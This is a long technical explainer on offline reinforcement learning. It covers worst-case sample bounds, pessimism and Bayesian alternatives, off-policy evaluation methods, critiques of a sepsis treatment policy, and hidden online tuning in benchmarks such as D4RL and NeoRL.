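Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved that realizability and good data can't always make up for a lack of completeness. They assumed that every policy's Q-function is linear in $d$ known features and that the data vary in every feature direction. A modest amount of such data would be enough for supervised learning, but in the worst case an offline learner needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to get close to the best policy over $H$ steps. With 10 features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion samples.

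Che gives two reasons. Errors in the targets can grow by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ at each step back from the end. Also, varied features don't ensure that the data include the route to the reward, since one policy's return may provide no information about another's.

Foster and colleagues (2021) then strengthened the coverage assumption. In their construction, the data cover every policy with a coefficient of at most 16, and the learner can represent every policy's Q-function. The number of samples the learner needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. For $10^{30}$ states, far fewer than the number of possible camera images, that is at least a constant times $10^{10}$ samples.

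The difficulty comes from data on states that no policy can reach. In Che's example, a dataset for a cleaning robot includes records of the robot sitting on a shelf, which it could never reach by itself. The learner can't identify these records as irrelevant, and they distort its other estimates.

Che also collects the later results. "Enough" data here means an amount that grows at most polynomially with the horizon, the number of features and the accuracy required, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

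| What the learner can represent | What the data cover | Complete trajectories? | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's values | Every feature direction | Not required | No |
| Every policy's values | Every policy | Not required | No |
| Every policy's values | Every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Every Bellman target | Every policy | Not required | Yes |
| Every Bellman target, with linear, non-random rewards | One good policy | Not required | Yes |
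| One policy's values | One good policy | Yes | No |

Complete trajectories help because they contain only states that some policy can reach, and because they allow targets that span several steps. The positive result in the third row, which Tkachuk and colleagues proved in 2024, is for linear Q-functions. The number of trajectories it requires grows with the seventh power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies that number by 128, and the algorithm is too slow to run on large problems.

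The negative results show that, in the worst case, no algorithm can succeed on every problem that meets the stated conditions, but a particular robot task may be much easier. In practice, these results help identify which assumptions a guarantee needs.

### What pessimism costs

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee only compares the learner with policies that the data cover. If arm B's true reward is 0.9, a learner that always picks A gets 0.3 less than it could on every pull and never collects the data that would show this.

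In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) split the possible loss into the loss from underrating a good policy and the loss from overrating a bad one. A penalty increases the first and reduces the second. They argue that this is usually a good trade, because the first depends on the uncertainty about one good policy, while the second depends on the uncertainty about the most uncertain policy. With broad data, the two are similar and pessimism helps little.

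A penalty for uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, but a penalty for distance from the behaviour policy, like CQL's, can keep ruling out better policies.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained standard offline algorithms with deliberately wrong rewards. They either set every reward to zero or reversed the sign of the true rewards. On many benchmark datasets, the resulting policies still performed well and behaved safely.

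The storeroom example shows how this can happen. Suppose every reward is zero and a pessimistic learner values anything outside the data at −10. The learner will never throw the parcel. If the parcel is lifted onto a shelf in every recorded run, the learner will lift it too, because that is the only way to stay within the data. It will still lift the parcel if the rewards are reversed, because lifting is then worth −5, which is better than −10.

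The result depends on what the data leave out. If the parcel stays on the floor in some runs, a learner trained with zero rewards has no reason to prefer lifting it, and one trained with reversed rewards prefers to leave it there. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to pessimism and data collection together. People tend to record behaviour that is at least reasonable, and pessimism keeps the agent within that behaviour over the long run as well as at the next step.

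Pessimism protects against mistakes in the reward, which online agents are known to exploit. It also makes a pessimistic agent's good score weak evidence that the agent learned from the rewards. Running the same algorithm with every reward set to zero would show how much the rewards contributed.

### Averaging over possible environments

A pessimistic learner maximizes its return in the worst environment consistent with the data. A Bayesian learner instead assigns a probability to each possible environment and maximizes the return averaged over them, which can reverse the choice between the two arms. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and each arm's mean has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After two successes in two pulls, B's expected mean is 3/4. After 60 successes in 100 pulls, A's is 61/102, or about 0.60. The Bayesian learner therefore picks B, whose mean has a 78% chance of being above 0.6.

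But the answer depends on the starting assumption. If we assume that most arms are poor, with an average of 0.1 that carries as much weight as ten pulls, B's expected mean is 0.25 and A's is 0.55. This assumption may be more realistic for a robot, since most ways of moving its motors accomplish nothing.

A Bayesian agent has a further advantage if it acts many times after deployment, because it can try the uncertain action and see what happens. Ghosh and colleagues (2022) argued that offline training should prepare policies to do this. The agent doesn't know which of the environments consistent with its data it will face, but it can learn about this from the rewards and states it observes, so its policy should take its recent history into account. Training still ends before deployment, and only the agent's memory changes afterwards.

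Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate this with two arms and 100 pulls per episode. One arm pays 1 half the time, and the data contain only that arm. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always picks the familiar arm. Without a penalty, it learns to try the other arm first and then commit to the better one. Suppose, to simplify, that it spends ten pulls on the new arm and then always chooses correctly:

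| True mean of the new arm | Pessimistic agent | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The adaptive agent gives up 0.03 per pull in the bad case to gain 0.30 in the good one.

### Long rollouts instead of a penalty

Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, uses long imagined rollouts instead of a penalty to stop the critic from overvaluing unfamiliar actions. It trains 100 models of the environment on the dataset and treats each as a possible environment. Each rollout uses one model throughout, so that the agent can learn to work out which environment it is in. The rollout stops when the models disagree about the next step more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

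Rollouts work like $n$-step targets, but with predicted rewards instead of recorded ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Long rollouts therefore replace errors in the critic with errors in the model, which is worthwhile only if the model stays accurate. Ni and colleagues found that layer normalization inside the model was important for this, because it limits how far each predicted step can move.

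NEUBAY's rollouts typically ran for 64 to 512 steps, whereas earlier methods kept rollouts short to limit model error. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts earlier, once disagreement reached its 90th percentile over the recorded steps, the average score on D4RL's running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5 and the critic's value estimates became far too high.

This approach still involves some caution, because its stopping rule limits imagined experience to places where the models roughly agree, and an uncertainty penalty uses much the same information about model agreement.

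Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and sorted them by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by coverage:

| Datasets | Number | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

It had the highest average score so far on seven datasets, but only three of the improvements were statistically significant. The best conservative method had a higher average on each of the four groups of tasks, by a small margin on D4RL's running tasks (83.6 against 80.1) and a large one in the ant mazes (64.9 against 28.8), where narrow data and collisions with walls make the environment hard to model.

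Conservative methods still perform best mainly where the data are narrow. On the Hopper dataset from a half-trained agent, adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. But penalties aren't a general fix for narrow data, because in the ant mazes even a small penalty made the results much worse.

It is also unclear how much of NEUBAY's performance comes from adapting after deployment. When Ni and colleagues trained a version whose policy sees only the current state, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL's running tasks but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on those of NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data. Removing memory had a much larger effect in the ant mazes, where the average over the four tasks with any success fell from 43.2 to 1.3.

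### Which aim to choose

Evidence on when to be more pessimistic is mixed. Ni and colleagues found that heavy penalties significantly hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, conclude instead that low-quality data call for more pessimism. Their method also learns many models, but it gives more weight to those that predict lower values, to a degree set by $\lambda$. On data from random behaviour, making the method more pessimistic raised the HalfCheetah score by 3%, left Hopper's almost unchanged and lowered Walker2d's by 5%. These results don't support their conclusion, and the changes are small enough to be noise.

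The best degree of pessimism also depends on what the agent will face. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that were trained offline with different balances between predicted reward and uncertainty and then continued learning online. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic did best when the task's dynamics and rewards changed, but no one could have predicted from the dataset whether the task would change.

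An agent can also aim to minimize its worst-case regret, which is a compromise between optimizing for the worst case and for the average. *Regret* is the difference between the best policy's return and the agent's own. Suppose one arm gives an average reward of 0.5 and the other could give anything from 0 to 1. Always choosing the familiar arm risks a regret of 0.5 if the unknown arm gives 1, and always choosing the unknown arm risks the same regret if it gives 0. Choosing each half the time reduces the worst-case regret to 0.25. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to show that minimizing the worst regret and maximizing the worst return can lead to different policies.

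Average-case learning makes most sense when the agent acts many times, sees the results and can recover from mistakes. A recommendation system that shows a dull film loses little and learns something. A doctor choosing a dose may get only one attempt, and good outcomes for other patients don't make up for a bad one. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical. Even then, pessimism protects only against outcomes that receive low reward, and it keeps the agent close to current practice whether or not that practice is safe.

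## Choosing a policy without running it

The degree of pessimism is one of many settings a developer has to choose. TD3+BC needs a strength for its cloning penalty, IQL needs an expectile, and a return-conditioned policy needs a return to request. Each setting produces a different policy, and a strictly offline developer can use only recorded data to choose between them. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) points out that most papers avoid this problem by reporting results for the best settings.

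In supervised learning, held-out data solve this problem because each example comes with the right answer. A classifier's error rate on 10,000 held-out examples has at least a 95% chance of being within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. For a policy, the right answer would be its return, which is unknown until someone runs the policy.

### Why held-out loss misleads

The critic's squared error on held-out transitions is an obvious substitute for running the policy, but it can be low even when the critic badly overvalues an unseen action. This error is the squared gap between each estimate and its Bellman target. The storeroom critic that values throwing the parcel at 8 also values carrying it in at 7.2, which exactly matches the Bellman target of 0.9 × 8. Its error is zero on every recorded step, and more records without throws wouldn't change that.

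Random outcomes cause a separate problem, even with full coverage. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, split the measured error into two parts. If $y$ is the Bellman target computed from a single recorded outcome, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}[y|s,a])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y|s,a)\big]$$

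The first term on the right measures how far the critic is from satisfying the Bellman equation. The second is noise whose size depends on the critic, because $y$ contains the critic's own estimate of the next state's value. In ordinary regression, by contrast, label noise adds the same amount to every candidate's error, so it doesn't change their ranking.

Take the conveyor belt that delivers a parcel to a place worth 10 half the time and loses it otherwise. Suppose each run has one step on the belt and a final step that pays 10 or 0, without discounting:

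| Critic | Value of belt | Value if delivered | Value if lost | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 10 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Wrong | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The wrong critic scores better because its values for the two outcomes are closer together. Removing the noise would require two independent outcomes from the same state and action, which a simulator can provide but a log usually can't.

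Picking the policy with the highest estimated value can also select a bad one. In the storeroom, it would select the policy that throws the parcel, which has an estimate of 7.2 at the door against 4.5 for the best policy. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in simulated robots in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 256 policies per task with three algorithms: behaviour cloning, critic-regularized regression (CRR) and D4PG, which follows its critic without being constrained to stay close to the data. The critics from training overestimated returns on every task, most of all for D4PG. On some humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest estimated returns but were actually the worst.

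### Reweighting recorded trajectories

Estimating a policy's return from data that another policy collected is called *off-policy evaluation*. *Importance sampling* does this without a critic. It gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the new policy $\pi$ would have been likelier to produce than the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. The estimate from one trajectory of $H$ steps is

$$\left(\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}\right)\left(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t\right)$$

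and the final estimate is the average over all the trajectories. It is correct on average if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take.

Multiplying the probability ratios from every step can make the estimate very inaccurate. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy picks each action with equal probability. Suppose the new policy always picks the first action, which earns 1 at each of 20 steps, so its true return is 20. A recorded trajectory has a weight of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, if it contains only the first action, and zero otherwise. Only about one trajectory in a million has a nonzero weight. With 10,000 trajectories, the estimate is 0 in about 99% of datasets, and in nearly all the others it is about 2,097.

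But those trajectories contain about 100,000 examples of the first action, enough to estimate its reward well. Importance sampling can't use them because it compares whole trajectories without accounting for the state they all pass through.

The method works much better for single decisions, and companies use it for those. It also works when the new policy stays very close to the old one. If the new policy makes no action more than 5% likelier than the old one did, the weight over 20 steps can't exceed $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.65. With continuous actions, a deterministic policy almost never matches a recorded action exactly, so *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) describes adding a little random noise to such policies before evaluating them.

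*Marginalized importance sampling* avoids the product by reweighting individual state-action pairs. Each pair's weight is how often the new policy visits it divided by how often it appears in the data. In the example, the weight is 2 for the first action and 0 for the other, regardless of episode length. In larger problems, a model has to learn these weights, and it has its own settings to choose.

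### Training a new critic to evaluate a policy

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) works like fitted Q-iteration, but with the policy held fixed:

1. For every recorded transition, compute the target $r + \gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$, using the action that the policy would take next.
2. Fit a new Q-function to these targets, and repeat.
3. Average the final Q-function's values for the policy's actions in the starting states.

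In the one-state example, FQE would use all 100,000 examples of the first action and get close to the right answer. But if the policy throws the parcel, the target contains the new critic's estimate of the value of throwing it, so FQE is prone to the same extrapolation error as training.

Evaluating a policy with a new critic can still help. Paine and colleagues re-evaluated every policy with FQE on the same data, and this greatly reduced the overestimates, probably because the policies had learned to exploit errors in the old critics rather than in the new ones. However, the value estimates for D4PG on the humanoid tasks remained much too high.

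FQE is used to choose hyperparameters, but it has its own, including network size, learning rate and stopping point. Miyaguchi (2022) argues in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* that this undermines FQE's practical use.

*Doubly robust* estimators start from a critic's estimate and use importance weights to correct it. For one decision, the estimate is

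$$\hat Q(s,\pi) + \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}\big(r - \hat Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $\hat Q(s,\pi)$ is the critic's average value for the actions the policy would take. Suppose the recorded robot lifts the parcel 10% of the time, for a reward of 5, and we want to evaluate always lifting it. The critic wrongly values lifting at 4. A recorded lift then gives 4 + 10 × (5 − 4) = 14, and any other recorded action gives 4, for an average of 5, which is correct. Plain importance sampling also averages 5, but from values of 50 and 0, so it varies five times as much.

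The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the critic or the weights are right. Neither helps with throwing, because no record contains a throw. Every weight is therefore zero, and the estimate is just the critic's 8. Over many steps the weights still multiply, and Jiang and Xie note that doubly robust methods need about as much data as importance sampling. Paine and colleagues expected these methods to offer little benefit for controlling robots from camera images, where both the critic and the weights tend to be poor.

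### How well the estimates rank policies

Estimates are good enough for choosing a policy if they rank the candidates in the right order. Researchers measure how accurate the ranking is with a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the estimated and true orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They also use *regret at k*, the difference in true value between the best candidate and the best of the $k$ policies that the estimates rank highest.

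Paine and colleagues compared each policy's estimated value with its average return over 100 test episodes. Ranking policies by their FQE values in the starting states worked best. For policies trained with cloning or CRR, the rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret at 5 was often close to zero. On the humanoid tasks, the correlation was low for D4PG and for all three algorithms ranked together. Ranking policies by the average error in their critics' targets worked poorly throughout. They suggest that this error is more informative about the critic than about the policy, which makes sense, because a critic can be very accurate about a bad policy.

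These results are encouraging for tuning one algorithm that stays near the data, but much less so for choosing between that kind of algorithm and one that strays further from the data. Low regret at 5 is also useful only if someone can run five policies and keep the best. Paine and colleagues took their FQE settings from an existing CRR implementation. They found that FQE's rankings were fairly stable as training continued, but left open how to choose its other settings.

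Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, built a test called DOPE to separate easy conditions from hard ones. One half uses RL Unplugged data from entire online training runs, with policies from offline algorithms trained on those same data. The other half uses D4RL data of mixed coverage, with policies that mostly learned online and are therefore more likely to take actions the data don't contain. Each task has 10 to 96 policies, and Fu and colleagues ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true value.

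Other tests have found no dependable estimator. In *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021), each standard estimator had a negative rank correlation on at least one task, where it ordered policies worse than random. The paper's method, which learns to rank from policies whose performance is already known, avoided negative correlations but had the best correlation on only 5 of 12 tasks. It also needs policies that have already been tested, which a new project may not have.

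Many tests also use policies that range from nearly random to expert. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), which evaluates a newer estimator based on diffusion models, uses ten policies of varying ability for each D4RL task. A developer comparing ten settings of one algorithm may have ten policies of similar quality, which are harder to rank.

### Tournaments between critics

Another approach is to choose the most accurate critic for a given policy. In 2021, Xie and Jiang proposed a tournament for this called BVFT. To compare two critics, it groups state-action pairs together if each critic gives them nearly equal values. It then averages each critic's Bellman targets within each group and checks which critic is closer to its own averages. If values range from 0 to 10 and are rounded to the nearest 0.5, there are only about 400 groups, however many states the problem has.

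On the conveyor belt, this selects the correct critic, whereas squared error selected the wrong one. The correct critic's targets for the belt average (10 + 0)/2 = 5, which matches its estimate, and its other values match too. The wrong critic also matches on the belt, but it values a delivered parcel at 7.5 when the average payment is 10. With more than two critics, each critic's score is its worst result against any other critic.

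*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) introduced a simpler tournament, and van der Laan and colleagues developed it further. Their method multiplies critic $i$'s error on each held-out transition by its disagreement with critic $j$, then averages:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum \big(Q_i(s,a)-Q_j(s,a)\big)\big(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',\pi)\big)\right|$$

The method subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the disagreement, and picks the critic whose worst score is lowest. Because the error isn't squared, random outcomes cancel out. Before the penalty, the wrong belt critic scores 3.1 when compared with the correct one, which scores 0. The calculation needs only averages, with no extra model to fit or tune. Van der Laan and colleagues report that, in tests on Hopper and DOPE, the basic version was competitive with the 2025 tournament and often more accurate on Hopper.

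A tournament between critics cannot test the value of an action that is missing from the data, such as throwing the parcel. Choosing a policy also requires comparing the winning critics' values across policies, and any error remaining in those values can still lead to the wrong choice.

### Warning signs during training

Researchers can check for a faulty critic before deploying a policy. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues proposed rules for reading CQL's training curves. If the average value of recorded actions rises and then falls, they treat the fall as overfitting and keep a policy from near the peak. If the critic can't fit its targets, they try a larger network. The tuned version of CQL in the comparison with cloning relied on similar adjustments. These curves can help tune one algorithm, but they can't rank runs with different penalties, because a stronger penalty changes the values directly.

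Xia and colleagues checked the value networks for their robots against annotated recordings. They measured whether values rose from one stage of the task to the next, how often values dropped during successful runs, and how sharply values fell when the robot made a mistake. The network with five past frames, which had led to the best policies on both tasks, also scored best on most of these measures.

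| Past frames | Stages in the right order | Fall after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 35.2 |
| 5 | 95.6% | 41.1 |
| 30 | 95.1% | 35.8 |

This is weak evidence that the measures predict success in general, because it comes from only three networks. The networks barely differ on the order of the stages, but they do differ in their response to mistakes. The checks wouldn't reveal an overvalued, unrecorded action, but they suit this system because its value network only labels recorded actions for imitation.

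### Treating sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they disagree about the doses. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues trained a policy called the AI Clinician on intensive-care records. They reported that its estimated value was reliably higher than that of the doctors' decisions, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

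Gottesman and colleagues responded in 2019 with guidelines for judging such claims. One concern was how many patients an estimate effectively depends on. If 999 patients have an importance weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the standard formula for *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about four. A policy that differs from doctors' decisions at many steps can easily produce weights this uneven.

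They also asked whether the records include everything that influenced the doctors. Suppose doctors give large doses to patients who look sicker than their charts suggest, and many of those patients die. The records then show large doses followed by deaths, and importance sampling, FQE and doubly robust estimators can all make the dose look like the cause. The mortality comparison has a similar weakness, because patients who need little treatment may be easier to match and more likely to survive.

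Wanjari's 2026 sepsis study, in which the policy chooses among 25 dose combinations, doesn't use these estimators. It evaluates the policy using the policy's own critic and agreement with doctors. Wanjari interprets an increase in the critic's value for the policy's choices, relative to its value for the doctors' choices, as a sign of better decisions. But this difference can never be negative for a policy that always chooses the action its critic rates highest, whatever happens to the patients.

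The study also counts agreement with doctors in the last steps of treatment as a sign of quality, whether the patient lived or died, but a policy that improved on the doctors would have to disagree with them somewhere. The study's policy agrees with doctors 64% of the time overall, so the records contain little direct evidence about whole treatments under it. If it matched doctors independently at each step with that probability, it would match them through 20 decisions for about one patient in 7,000.

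### What developers can choose offline

Importance sampling can compare policies reliably for single decisions with known, well-randomized action probabilities. For longer tasks, offline selection is best supported for tuning one algorithm that keeps its policy close to a broad dataset. FQE can then produce a shortlist, and a few careful test runs can determine which policy to use.

The evidence doesn't support using FQE alone to choose between a cautious policy and one that often takes actions outside the data, or to certify how much better a policy is than current practice. Tournaments may make FQE's settings easier to choose, but they still need data on the actions being evaluated. Testing a sepsis policy by running it would require a clinical trial.

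## Benchmarks and hidden online tuning

A researcher with a simulator can choose hyperparameters by running the trained policies instead of estimating their returns from old data. For example, they can train policies with 20 different settings, run each policy for 100 episodes and report the best. The result counts as offline because the policies were trained only on the fixed dataset, but choosing the settings took 2,000 episodes that a hospital or a factory couldn't run.

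When Fu and colleagues released D4RL, they warned that extensive tuning in the simulator leads to overoptimistic expectations, and they set aside some tasks for tuning and others for final scores. Many researchers have still tuned on the tasks they report. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found that many papers report scores after extensive tuning of this kind and rarely make clear how many test runs it took. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains a policy to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, chose its main settings by simulation and describes this practice as common in the field.

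The simulator can also help decide when to stop training. In *Minari*, a library of reproducible datasets, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report the best checkpoint from each training run because some methods diverge late in training. They warn that such scores are optimistic. Methods that learn a model of the environment have often copied the simulator's rule for ending an episode. Jackson and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, but call it an unrealistic assumption.

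### Picking the best of many runs

Suppose 20 policies all have a true average score of 50, and single episodes vary around it with a standard deviation of 20. If a researcher runs each policy for ten episodes, each measured average has a standard error of 6.3. The highest of the 20 averages is expected to be about 1.87 standard errors too high, so the reported score will be about 62. Scoring the winner only on new episodes would remove this upward bias.

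Re-evaluating the best policy on new episodes doesn't remove the advantage of online tuning when hyperparameter settings affect true performance. Suppose true scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 across settings, and the researcher measures each one exactly. The best of 20 policies then has a true score of about 69, but a developer who can run only one policy, with randomly chosen settings, should expect 50. Another researcher who tried only four settings of the same method would report about 60, nine points lower.

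### Scores for a given number of trials

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose reporting how a method's score depends on the number of policies a developer can run, which they call the *online evaluation budget*. Let $V_1 \le \dots \le V_N$ be the true returns of $N$ trained policies. If the developer draws $b$ of them at random and keeps the best, its expected return is

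$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right]$$

The bracket is the probability that policy $i$ is the best one drawn. (The paper's formula also divides by $N$, which must be a slip, because the probabilities already add up to 1.) Here are two invented methods with three policies each:

| Returns of the three policies | Budget of 1 | Budget of 2 | Budget of 3 |
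|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 42, 44 | 42.0 | 42.9 | 43.3 |
| 10, 20, 60 | 30.0 | 41.1 | 47.8 |

The first method is the better choice for a developer who can run one or two policies. A paper that reported only each method's best policy would make the second look better, by 60 to 44.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found the same kind of reversal in Hopper results that Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) had published with *NeoRL*, a benchmark designed to resemble real applications. BREMEN is a method that learns a model of the environment. The scores are raw returns:

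| Method | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Budget of 8 | All settings (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 (3) |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 (30) |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,742 | 1,986 | 2,062 (12) |
| Critic-regularized regression | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 (12) |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 (12) |

CQL clearly wins when each method can use all its settings, but it had ten times as many as behavioral cloning. When each method can try only one setting, cloning and CQL are almost level. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then gave cloning, CQL and TD3+BC equal numbers of settings on simulated energy management, stock trading and industrial control. Cloning was again competitive when only a few settings could be tried.

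They note that their measure is less useful where trials are risky. It counts only the best policy found, so a policy that crashes a car during selection doesn't lower the score.

### A common test for ten algorithms

Jackson and colleagues sort methods by how much they use the real environment:

| Setting | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Train one policy | Change nothing |
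| Selection before deployment | Train several policies, test them a limited number of times and keep the best | Change nothing |
| Selection after deployment | Train several policies | Switch between them as results come in |
| Offline-to-online | Train one policy | Continue training it on new data |

Many papers present their results as offline even though they selected policies by testing them online before deployment, without stating a limit on that testing. Jackson and colleagues define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each hyperparameter, used for every dataset. Under this definition, an algorithm that needs a different range for each task counts as several methods.

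Their evaluation simulates a developer who pays for every test episode:

1. Train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the method's range, and record each policy's scores over many episodes.
2. Draw eight of the policies and treat them as the arms of a bandit. Each pull reveals the score of a single episode.
3. Choose which policy to pull by its average so far plus a bonus for having had few pulls. (This is the optimistic counterpart of the lower bounds used in pessimism.)
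4. After each pull, record the true average score of the policy that looks best. Repeat the simulation 500 times and average the results.

Testing more policies sometimes led to a worse choice. On data from a half-trained Hopper agent, some ReBRAC policies scored lower on average than the reliable ones but higher in their best episodes. Jackson and colleagues call these *distractor policies*. Suppose a reliable policy always scores 80, while each distractor scores 100 in 40% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 64. After one episode each, the chance that at least one distractor looks best is 40% with one distractor, 64% with two and 78% with three. The developer needs to run the same policy for repeated episodes to correct this mistake.

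Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC was the best on five datasets for at least some budgets, and IQL on four. The papers that introduced three model-based methods (MOPO, MOReL and COMBO) reported gains, but the only D4RL tasks they used were the running tasks. In the new tests, these methods never ranked above sixth or beat behavior cloning at any budget outside the running tasks.

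These rankings also depend on the implementations. Jackson and colleagues' version of CQL averages about 42 over 15 locomotion datasets, while An and colleagues' rerun averaged 73.7 over 18 similar ones. Jackson and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for ReBRAC. If they used that value in the large ant maze too, ReBRAC would have been at a serious disadvantage there, since Tarasov and colleagues found that it needed 0.999 for the ant mazes.

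To make components easier to compare, Jackson and colleagues rewrote the algorithms with as few differences in code as possible, then combined most of them into one program, *Unifloral*. Researchers can turn each component on or off, including IQL's expectile, EDAC's diversity loss, cloning penalties and a learned model. *Unifloral* does not include CQL. The paper reports average speed-ups of 131.5 and 74.8 times over two existing libraries, but the training times in its table imply about 14 and 11. Even the smaller speed-ups make wide searches over settings much faster.

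TD3-AWR, built with Unifloral, is ReBRAC with IQL's advantage weights in its cloning term. At every budget of test episodes, it beat ReBRAC on six of the nine datasets and IQL on seven. However, ReBRAC and IQL were chosen because both had done well on those same nine datasets. Choosing algorithms by their earlier results is a kind of tuning that no count of test episodes includes, and it can be checked for only on new tasks.

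### What D4RL leaves out

The data for D4RL's running tasks all came from reinforcement learning agents that were untrained, half-trained or fully trained. Some datasets mix data from two of these levels or contain a training log. Fu and colleagues also included mazes, human demonstrations, traffic and driving in D4RL because they thought that data from trained agents alone gave a misleading sense of progress, but researchers mostly used the running tasks. Jackson and colleagues list the tasks on which ten offline algorithms were originally tested. All ten were tested on at least some of the running tasks, four on the ant mazes, and none on driving or traffic.

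Fu and colleagues acknowledge that D4RL lacks the large sets of possible actions found in recommendation systems and has little randomness. Because it has so little randomness, D4RL can't reveal when a method favors actions that led to high returns only by chance, an error that return-conditioned policies can make.

Many of the running tasks are also too easy to distinguish between good methods. On the new Hopper datasets in Minari, six algorithms average between 94.5 and 96.1, and plain behavior cloning gets 95.4. The robot-hand tasks are still hard when the data come from people or from policies trained to imitate them. No algorithm scored above 27.6 on such data for opening a door, hammering a nail or moving a ball.

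D4RL's software is no longer maintained, so Younis and colleagues regenerated its datasets with current simulators. They store the random seeds, software versions and environment settings needed to produce the data again. The new ant mazes changed the comparison between algorithms. The original scores below come from Emmons and colleagues for cloning and from Kostrikov and colleagues for CQL and IQL:

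| Method | Original ant mazes | Regenerated ant mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 16.7 | 47.0 |
| CQL | 50.6 | 31.9 |
| IQL | 63.0 | 48.6 |

Reporting the best checkpoint can't explain the whole change, because it should raise every score, and two fell. But Younis and colleagues didn't tune the algorithms for the new data, so CQL and IQL might do better with other settings. They attribute the change in cloning's score to a new maze implementation and new runs from the planner. IQL's large lead over cloning in the original mazes therefore came partly from how those datasets were made.

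### Narrower data and harder tasks

Qin and colleagues built NeoRL on the premise that companies don't let their systems explore. Its datasets contain 99, 999 or 9,999 trajectories from policies that achieve about 25%, 50% or 75% of an expert's return. The tasks include controlling robots and industrial systems, trading stocks and managing energy storage in buildings. A separate policy of similar skill provides test data, so developers can check a policy on data it wasn't trained on.

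NeoRL also compared offline policies with the behaviour policy run without added noise. On most tasks, Qin and colleagues collected data with noise added to some of the behaviour policy's actions, which lowers its return. If the behaviour policy earns 100 without noise and 85 with it, an offline policy that earns 95 beats the dataset but would be a bad replacement for the noise-free policy. Many of the offline methods didn't clearly beat the noise-free policy, and behaviour cloning did better than they did on nearly half of the tasks. Choosing a policy by offline evaluation was hardly better than choosing one at random.

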